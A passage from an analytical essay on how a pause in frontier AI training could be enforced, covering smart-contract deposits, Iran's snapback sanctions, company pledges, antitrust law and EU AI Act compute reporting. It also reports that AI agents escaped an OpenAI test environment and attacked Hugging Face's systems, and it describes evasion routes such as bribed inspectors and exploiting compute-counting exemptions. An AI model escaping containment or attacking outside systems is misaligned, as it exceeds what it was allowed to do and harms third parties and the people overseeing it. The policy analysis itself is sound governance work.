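The program can read only data on the ledger, so somebody has to report a training run inside B's data centre, and a false report triggers a payout just as a true one would. Programmers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any person or system that supplies outside facts to a smart contract. *Town Crier* (Zhang and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution, in which secure hardware fetches data from a website and signs it. The signature is evidence that the website displayed the data, but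 the data may still be wrong. Attestations from B's chips could serve as reports in a similar way, but any chips that B had hidden would send none.

Researchers have written very little about using these mechanisms to enforce an AI pause. *Accountable Computing On-Chain Contracts for AI Agents Supervision* (Riard, 2026), a post to a mailing list for Bitcoin developers, makes a related proposal. A group of users locks up a reward, and an AI agent can collect it only by proving, before a deadline, that its answer meets conditions the users set. As far as Riard knows, nobody has studied this kind of supervision well, and he wrote five days later that the necessary cryptography was still at too early a stage.

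His scheme also pays for proof that a computation happened, but to recover its deposit at the end of a pause, B would have to prove that a computation did not happen anywhere. No cryptographic proof can cover a building that nobody knows about. A more workable contract would take the deposit only if someone submitted evidence of a violation, such as two conflicting records that B had signed. This would catch careless forgery but would not reveal a secret site.

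For anything else, the contract needs human inspectors, and the size of the deposit makes them worth bribing. If five of nine inspectors must confirm a violation, B can save its $100 billion by persuading five of them to keep quiet, and could offer each almost $20 billion. A rival that wanted to ruin B could pay five inspectors to report a false violation. Adding inspectors would make both kinds of bribery more expensive, but governments employ most of the qualified people and can pressure them without paying.

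Faults in the code are another danger. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and drained 3.6 million ether. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the money, while a minority kept the old version. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled a shared program that controlled digital wallets made by the company Parity, which froze more than 500,000 ether, and Ethereum's users didn't agree to change the ledger to recover it. A and B would therefore depend on the ledger's other users. A mistaken payment would be final unless those users agreed to reverse it, and if they were willing to do that, they could also reverse a payment that B owed.

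The deposit also needs a currency. Cryptocurrencies fluctuate so much in value that a deposit that is sufficient in January might be too small by June. Tokens backed by dollars are steadier, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them, so the deposit would again depend on an intermediary.

### A veto turned round

The one large test of an automatic penalty between rival powers used sanctions instead of money. Between 2006 and 2010, the Security Council passed six resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to accept limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231.

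Negotiators had to decide what would happen if Iran broke the deal. A Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains how resolution 2231 avoided this problem. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council would then have 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the six old resolutions would take effect again.

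Under this mechanism, which lawyers and diplomats call "snapback", a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions rather than block them. It no longer needed anyone's agreement, because it could veto the resolution that would keep sanctions lifted. Votes from Russia and China for continued relief couldn't override that veto.

Galbraith divides such a rule into who may trigger it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes. Resolution 2231 let any one of seven states, including Iran, act on its own belief, with a delay of 30 days. The deal also called for a dispute procedure first, which brought the minimum delay to 65 days. Galbraith thought these terms gave just enough protection against arbitrary use to be lawful, and advised the Council to set a higher bar in most future cases. The low bar helped make the deal possible, because the states most worried about Iranian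 cheating didn't have to rely on anyone else's vote.

An early attempt to use the rule failed. In 2020 the United States announced that it was triggering snapback. It had left the deal two years earlier, but argued that it could still do so because resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Most other Council members rejected the claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Iran's mission to the UN later said the Council had confirmed that Washington had no standing. The sanctions would therefore return automatically only if enough other states accepted that the trigger was valid.

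### The trigger in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France told the Council that Iran had stopped meeting its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded every limit in the deal. The three countries had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

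On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend resolution 2231 by six months. According to a UN Secretariat note quoted in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025), all six resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

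The rule worked as its drafters intended, but if France's account is right, the notice came about six years after the first violations. The sanctions returned automatically, but three governments first had to decide to start the process. They probably hesitated partly because they could use the mechanism only once. They also had a deadline, because their power to restore sanctions would have expired with resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

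Russia, China and Iran deny that any of this had legal effect. At a Council meeting in March 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), Russia argued that the three European states couldn't use the deal's remedies because they had broken it, by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping sanctions in place after October 2023. Russia also argued that they had never properly started the dispute procedure. It concluded that their notice was void and that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, ending the sanctions for good.

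The United Kingdom replies that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of what it believes is significant non-performance. The resolution's wording supports this argument better than Russia's. Russia's best point concerns the dispute procedure, which is in the deal but not in the paragraphs that restore the sanctions. No court has ruled on either argument, and each side has acted as if it were right.

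### Sanctions that only some states apply

The Secretariat put the sanctions list back online, and the European Union reinstated its own measures within two days. In other countries, the sanctions took practical effect only once governments updated their national laws, according to SBS. Middle East Eye reported that Russia said it would not enforce them. France told the Council in March 2026 that states from several regions had begun to apply the sanctions and were asking the sanctions committee for exemptions.

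That committee has barely functioned. It had no permanent chair in March 2026, and Russia and China blocked the report it owes the Council every 90 days. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that in June they tried and failed to stop the Council from discussing it. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat produce temporary reports instead.

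A panel of independent experts was also supposed to investigate violations of the sanctions. Council members have to appoint the experts by consensus, and *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they failed to agree for a year. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the extension of the panel's mandate. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions one possible substitute, a monitoring team of willing states like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea.

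Resolution 2231 had reversed the effect of the veto for only one decision, the return of the sanctions. The ordinary rules still applied to appointing a chair, approving reports and renewing the experts' mandate, which gave Russia and China other chances to obstruct. A treaty on AI would have to reverse the default for all such decisions. It could, for example, name the inspectors in advance and keep them in office until a majority voted to remove them, but it still couldn't make an unwilling state search its own ports.

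The economic effect is harder to judge, because Iran was already under heavy American sanctions. Clingendael's *Sanctions without shock* (2026) puts Iran's oil exports at about 1.5 million barrels a day, mostly sold through covert channels, and predicts that the UN measures alone would change that volume little. The American sanctions also make it harder to judge how well the threat of snapback deters violations. The threat didn't stop Iran from exceeding the deal's limits, but Iran began doing so after the United States had left the deal and taken away much of what Iran gained from it. Iran therefore had less to lose than the negotiators had assumed in 2015.

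The sanctions also did not restore inspections. Iran had recently signed an agreement to resume cooperation with the IAEA, but it moved to suspend that agreement once the sanctions returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The loss of access began before snapback, as inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. In November 2026 the G7 countries were still asking Iran to let the inspectors back in, according to *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

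### When nobody can stop the penalty

If A and B copied the 30-day rule, B could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 hidden H100s the day before the penalty began. A 65-day process would give B time for two such runs. A shorter delay would suit a training pause better, but it would leave less time to discover that a sensor had failed or an inspector had lied.

Iran's reaction also suggests a weakness of deposits. Once B has forfeited its whole deposit, the deposit no longer deters it from expelling the inspectors and training openly. The parties could limit this problem by dividing the deposit into ten equal parts and having B forfeit one for each violation. But in the example above, each part would be $10 billion, which is too little to deter a violation worth $100 billion. To make each part $100 billion, B would have to deposit $1 trillion.

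One automatic penalty can also trigger another. Suppose country A's sensors wrongly report a violation by country B, and B forfeits its deposit. B's government knows it complied, so it suspends inspections in protest. Under a second clause, that suspension counts as a violation and automatically cuts off chip exports. Both governments might have preferred to talk after the first error. The agreement could let either leader delay a penalty once, for a few days. That would give them time to correct a mistake, but it would also give a cheater a few extra days.

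### Forfeiture in court

A deposit large enough to deter cheating may be too large for a court to enforce. American courts usually refuse to enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. The size of the deposit depends on what the party paying it would gain by cheating, which may have little to do with what the other party would lose. The other party could argue that nobody can calculate the loss from a broken pause, and courts do allow more latitude when a loss is hard to prove.

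English law is more permissive. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether a penalty was out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In a case decided alongside it, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, even though the overstay had cost the operator nothing directly. Preventing a dangerous training run is surely a legitimate interest, but a court that upheld an £85 charge might not uphold the loss of a $100 billion deposit. States could avoid the question by setting up the deposit in a treaty, because these rules are part of national contract law.

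Sanctions law could stop the payment. If the recipient is under American sanctions, an American developer may break the law by funding a contract that pays it, even if a program sends the money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not block certain smart contracts as property, because nobody could own or change them. An emergency switch controlled by the parties would help protect a deposit against code faults, but would also make it look more like ordinary property that a government can freeze.

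The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act also generally prevents creditors from seizing funds that a foreign central bank holds for its own account, unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived that immunity. B would therefore have to sign a waiver when it paid the deposit. If B later withdrew the waiver, A would have to argue in court over the penalty, and the deposit was meant to avoid that.

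If B's deposit is forfeited by mistake, it is unclear who would repay it. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a faulty trading platform sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether the other side had knowingly exploited an error, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the code. A programmer who wrote a deposit contract years before a sensor failed would have known nothing about the failure, so B might not recover its money on that ground. B could sue the inspectors who sent the false report, but no inspection company could repay $100 billion.

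## Promises between AI companies to slow down or pause

Companies can promise each other to slow down without waiting for a treaty, and in 2026 the leading American developers came close to doing so. None of them put down a deposit, and a company that breaks its promise faces no automatic penalty. How binding the promises are depends on their wording and on whether anyone can sue a violator.

### What the companies promised

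Anthropic made the oldest of these pledges in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, when it promised to pause the training of more capable models whenever it couldn't meet its own safety standards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and relies mainly on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was free to rewrite the policy, so nobody outside the company could hold it to the old version.

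In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, but the letter didn't commit their employers to anything.

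That month about 1,200 AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out the three steps he proposed. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, possibly including limits on training compute. Finally, other countries, including authoritarian ones, would join.

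Only the first step, letting in outside evaluators, came with a promise. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would get desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could question employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were just unfavourable. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) answered "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't commit him to any policy.

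Evaluators with that much access could check a pause far more easily than one state can check another's data centre, because they could read the training logs and talk to the engineers. Amodei compares them to the officials who supervise banks from inside. But bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave. Letting evaluators in also doesn't slow training by itself, since a company could keep training as fast as it can while they report on it accurately.

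### "Believe" and "should"

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of the layers limits compute or requires a company to report it.

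The companies wrote that they "believe each company should implement" these layers. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that such a sentence was false. According to the official, the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

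In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies describe themselves as "committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. This is a promise, but it has no deadline and no consequence for breaking it.

The former official's committee reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. It can approve a risky purchase on conditions, which it writes into a mitigation agreement. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

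| | Mitigation agreement | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Specific acts, often with deadlines | "Robust" internal controls |
| Who checks | Officials, often with a monitor they approve | An auditor that the company chooses |
| Who gets the reports | The government | The company's board |
| After a breach | A fine, or a new review of the purchase | Nothing specified |

In 2024 the committee disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaching an agreement connected with its purchase of Sprint. Lawyers could redraft the Accord to resemble that agreement. For example, the third layer might require each company to give a named auditor its compute records by the fifth of every month, and to pay a fixed sum for each day of delay. But better drafting wouldn't be enough. A buyer accepts the committee's terms because the president can otherwise block the purchase, whereas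 the six companies didn't need permission to train their next models.

### Since October

The companies have not announced a joint limit on training. The clearest restraint since then came from Anthropic alone. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the announcement. Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, but an outsider who never saw the original schedule can't tell how much time the company gave up.

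Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation. They include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and government power to block dangerous training inside a company as well as the release of a finished model. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei regards all five as a minimum.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture earns about $200 million a year from the company it evaluates, which gives it a strong financial reason to want the contract renewed. Monitors in mitigation agreements have a similar conflict because the company usually pays them, but they need the government's approval and report to the government.

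### What a court would enforce

Suppose two American developers, X and Y, want a pause that a judge would uphold. They sign a contract that bars both from training runs above 10^26 FLOP before 30 June 2027. A named auditor will count the compute, and a company that breaks the promise must delete the resulting model.

American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange for it. When AI companies agree with each other to slow down or pause, each company's promise is given in exchange for the other's. Anthropic's pledge on evaluators doesn't meet this test, because Anthropic asked for nothing in return. OpenAI later made a matching pledge, but that doesn't turn the two into a bargain. Courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on a one-sided promise, but OpenAI would have to show what it gave up in reliance on Anthropic's.

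The terms must also be definite enough for a judge to recognise a breach. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is definite if the contract specifies whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards it. A promise to "slow the pace" is too vague, because it doesn't specify how slow the pace must be or what it should be compared with.

If X breaks the contract, the usual remedy is money to cover Y's loss, but Y can hardly prove how many customers it would have kept if X hadn't trained a better model. The companies could agree on a sum in advance, but that raises the same legal problems as a forfeited deposit. A court order to stop training would be more useful to Y, and a judge can issue a temporary one within days if Y learns about the training run in time.

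A court will enforce a contract between two AI companies to pause training only if someone sues. Generally, only the companies can sue, along with any third party they intended to give that right. If both companies no longer want the pause, neither will sue the other, and the public has no claim. They could avoid this by naming a safety organisation in the contract, giving it the right to sue, and requiring its consent to any change. Without that consent requirement, the companies could agree to cancel the pause at any time.

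### A developer in China

If Y is Chinese, an American judgment won't help X much, because China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Arbitration looks better, at least in theory. X and Y could agree that private arbitrators in Singapore will decide any dispute. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 states, including China and the United States, must recognise the arbitrators' award unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. If Y loses and doesn't pay, X can ask a court in any of those states to seize Y's assets there.

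This procedure was designed for commercial debts and is slow. A full arbitration often takes more than a year, while a forbidden training run could finish in a month, so Y could have its model before X won damages. Singapore's arbitration centre can appoint an emergency arbitrator, who normally decides within about two weeks, but X couldn't rely on a court in mainland China to enforce a provisional order from abroad. If Y had few assets outside China, X would also depend on a Chinese court to collect damages.

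That court could refuse to enforce an award that violates Chinese public policy. Courts usually interpret this exception narrowly, but China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, with some exemptions. Y could therefore argue that the pause was illegal from the start. Both countries apply the Convention only to commercial disputes, so Y could also argue that the Convention doesn't cover a safety pact.

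Even a flawless contract would bind only the companies. If the Chinese or US government ordered a developer in its country to resume training, the developer would obey, and the other party would be left with a claim for damages against a company that had followed its own country's law.

### When rivals agree to hold back

An agreement between X and Y to pause may itself be illegal, even if both companies are American. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without this weighing, including bare agreements to fix prices or restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pause as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then probably not make it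 legal.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, saying that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't defend the agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants had jointly refused new cases until their pay rose. The Court ruled the boycott illegal without weighing its social benefits.

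Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after Amodei's first essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is very close to the Court's reasoning about the engineers. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

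The subscribers' complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

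An antitrust plaintiff must prove a shared commitment but not a valid contract. The same exchange of posts could therefore be too vague for Anthropic to enforce against OpenAI but definite enough for customers to sue over. But the subscribers' case has obvious gaps. Musk's three words hardly amount to a commitment, and the subscribers must also show that the agreement made their products worse. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case, partly by invoking arbitration, but in November a judge refused to separate it from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether anyone broke the law.

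Plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit collect three times their loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and that a pause makes a year's subscription worth 5 percent less. Their loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, all of which they could collect from any one defendant. Anthropic, which Hot Air values at about $1.5 trillion, could afford that. The companies may worry more about years of litigation, an injunction against further cooperation, or prosecution, since violating section 1 of the Sherman Act can also be a crime.

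European law is at least as explicit. Article 101 of the EU treaty names agreements that limit technical development, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions beyond what the law required. Roger Alford, a former official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, sees a similar danger if AI companies agree not to deploy safety measures. A pause would have the opposite aim, but it would also limit technical development.

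### Getting permission to pause

According to Clubic, David Lawrence, another former Justice Department official, views such agreements more favourably. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects these agreements. That doctrine allows a restriction if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. For example, two companies that built a safety test together might lawfully agree not to release models until they had run it. A promise only to stop training would be much harder to defend this way because it isn't part of a joint project.

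John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created a problem for themselves by how they talked about slowing down, when they could have stressed shared safety protocols and let slower releases follow. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes jointly slowing down from jointly funding safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second arrangement is legally safer because each company can still move as fast as it wants, but for the same reason it is nearly useless as a pause.

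American law offers several partial ways around the antitrust problem. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition, and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research. The Justice Department can issue a letter saying it doesn't currently intend to challenge a plan, though private plaintiffs may still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate on medical equipment. This option comes closest to the waiver Amodei requested, but the president would first have to find that there is a threat to national defence, and Trump has called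 the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Companies also lack general guidance. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, explains that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked the public for advice on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One group suggested a safe zone for research partners with up to 25 percent of a market, which would probably exclude the companies whose pause matters most. Congress could pass an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to one.

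The European Union can exempt an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition. In 1999 the Commission cleared an agreement in which manufacturers stopped making the least efficient washing machines, partly because customers would save electricity. X and Y would have a harder case to make, because their customers would get nothing new during the pause and the benefit would be avoiding a disaster. The companies would also have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualified, because the Commission no longer approves such agreements in advance.

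### Breaking a public promise

A pledge that isn't a contract can still create liability if it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements that matter to consumers. In 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with photos from customers it had misled. A similar order would be a strong remedy for a forbidden training run, at least if nobody had copied the model. But a company that changes its policy openly, as Anthropic did in February, is less exposed to a deception claim than one that breaks the policy while still advertising it.

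Customers may sue as well. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* describes two subscribers' complaint that Anthropic advertised plans with "5x or 20x more usage" although weekly caps prevented it. A federal judge in California let their deceptive-advertising and contract claims proceed in November 2026. A safety pledge would be harder to sue over, because these subscribers bought a plan for its advertised usage, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to give METR access.

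Investors are more plausible plaintiffs now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be observing a pause and its share price fell when this was revealed, shareholders could allege fraud. The Accord's cautious wording would help its signatories. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere statement of belief isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead by leaving out important facts about its basis. A company that signed "we believe" while planning no audit would therefore face greater legal risk than one whose audit failed. A successful suit would compensate shareholders for their losses but wouldn't require anyone to stop training.

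### Whether voluntary promises are worth having

The clear advantage of voluntary promises is speed. Anthropic committed to evaluators on the day Amodei proposed them, and OpenAI paused some training after the July attack without waiting for a law. The companies also know which kinds of training are risky, which a regulator would first have to learn. One company's practice can also spread to others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it.

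Biologists set a precedent in 1974, when leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied until scientists agreed on safety rules the following year. But those laboratories depended largely on public grants and did not risk losing a trillion-dollar market to competitors that ignored the request.

AI companies face pressure from rivals, and the record suggests that it matters. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it gave up that promise, and the employees who signed the July letter described the same pressure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks companies already have a strong incentive to fix unsafe models, because customers won't buy them. That incentive may work for faults customers notice, but it works less well for a training run whose worst risks fall on people who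 aren't customers.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, calls the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. This objection is strongest against limits that freeze the current ranking of companies. A compute ceiling high enough to affect only the leaders would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI but not a start-up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues say any policy must avoid disadvantaging cautious developers and concentrating power in a few companies. If pacing became necessary, they recommend that developers move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and wider use of existing AI.

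Foreign rivals are the hardest problem. Amodei wants to slow down but also widen the American lead over China, partly through chip controls. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, likened the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not if it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack with Chinese developers might do more to bring about a pause than tighter export controls, though American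 companies would be sharing it with the competitors they most fear.

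## Laws that require developers to report compute

A government that signs an agreement on compute will normally need a law to make its own companies comply, because companies can drop pledges they wrote themselves, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The European Union, several American states and China already have laws that could partly serve this purpose. The EU's AI Act is the most useful template because it requires developers to report how much compute they use.

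### Counting to 10^25

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

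A developer can count from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H a chip's top speed, and U the average share of that speed in use. For B's declared run, this gives 50,000 × 10^7 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP. For many large language models the developer can instead use

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens also comes to about 2 × 10^26. The Commission accepts either method. A treaty should probably ask for both, because they draw on different records. A developer that understated how long its chips ran would then also have to misstate the size of its model or its data.

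Neither formula specifies which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The rule probably also covers the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which a rule limited to parameter updates would exclude. Operations count equally at any precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the total.

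The guidelines don't count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training reward models, which grade a model's answers. They also exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. These exemptions make sense in a law about products, but a state could exploit them to get around a pause. Its developer might post synthetic data on an obscure website so that the compute used to generate it isn't counted, or use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model that it never sells and report only the smaller model's compute.

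Developers are also allowed to report an estimate that is wrong by up to 30 percent of the reported figure, as long as it is their best judgement. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the 10^25 threshold without notifying anyone. For B's run, 30 percent is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times the threshold, so rivals would need a tighter margin.

### Two weeks' notice

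A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. B's run would cross 10^25 FLOP on its sixth day, so if the two weeks started only then, the notice could arrive on day 20, after B had used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The notice must give the amount of compute to two significant digits and explain the method. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

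Models that nobody sells are harder to cover because the Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under the guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle starts when its main training run begins.

In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the incidents had raised doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape testing. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. If the Act does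 not apply until a model goes on sale, it would be a poor basis for enforcing a pause, because a developer that broke the pause would be unlikely to sell the model.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under *Article 93*, it can also require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

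The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the same access as the developer's own employees, including the model's weights and the machines that host it. Evaluators can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they are testing. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. Accenture's reported contract with Anthropic would count against Accenture in that judgment.

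Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. That is most of the 29 days that a run of 10^25 FLOP would take on 10,000 hidden H100s. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before then, such as keeping a model off the market, if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. But it has no express power to halt a training run. A lawyer could argue that its power to require measures to reduce risk covers a halt, but the Commission can use that power only after it has evaluated the model.

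The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq's description of the requests doesn't mention compute.

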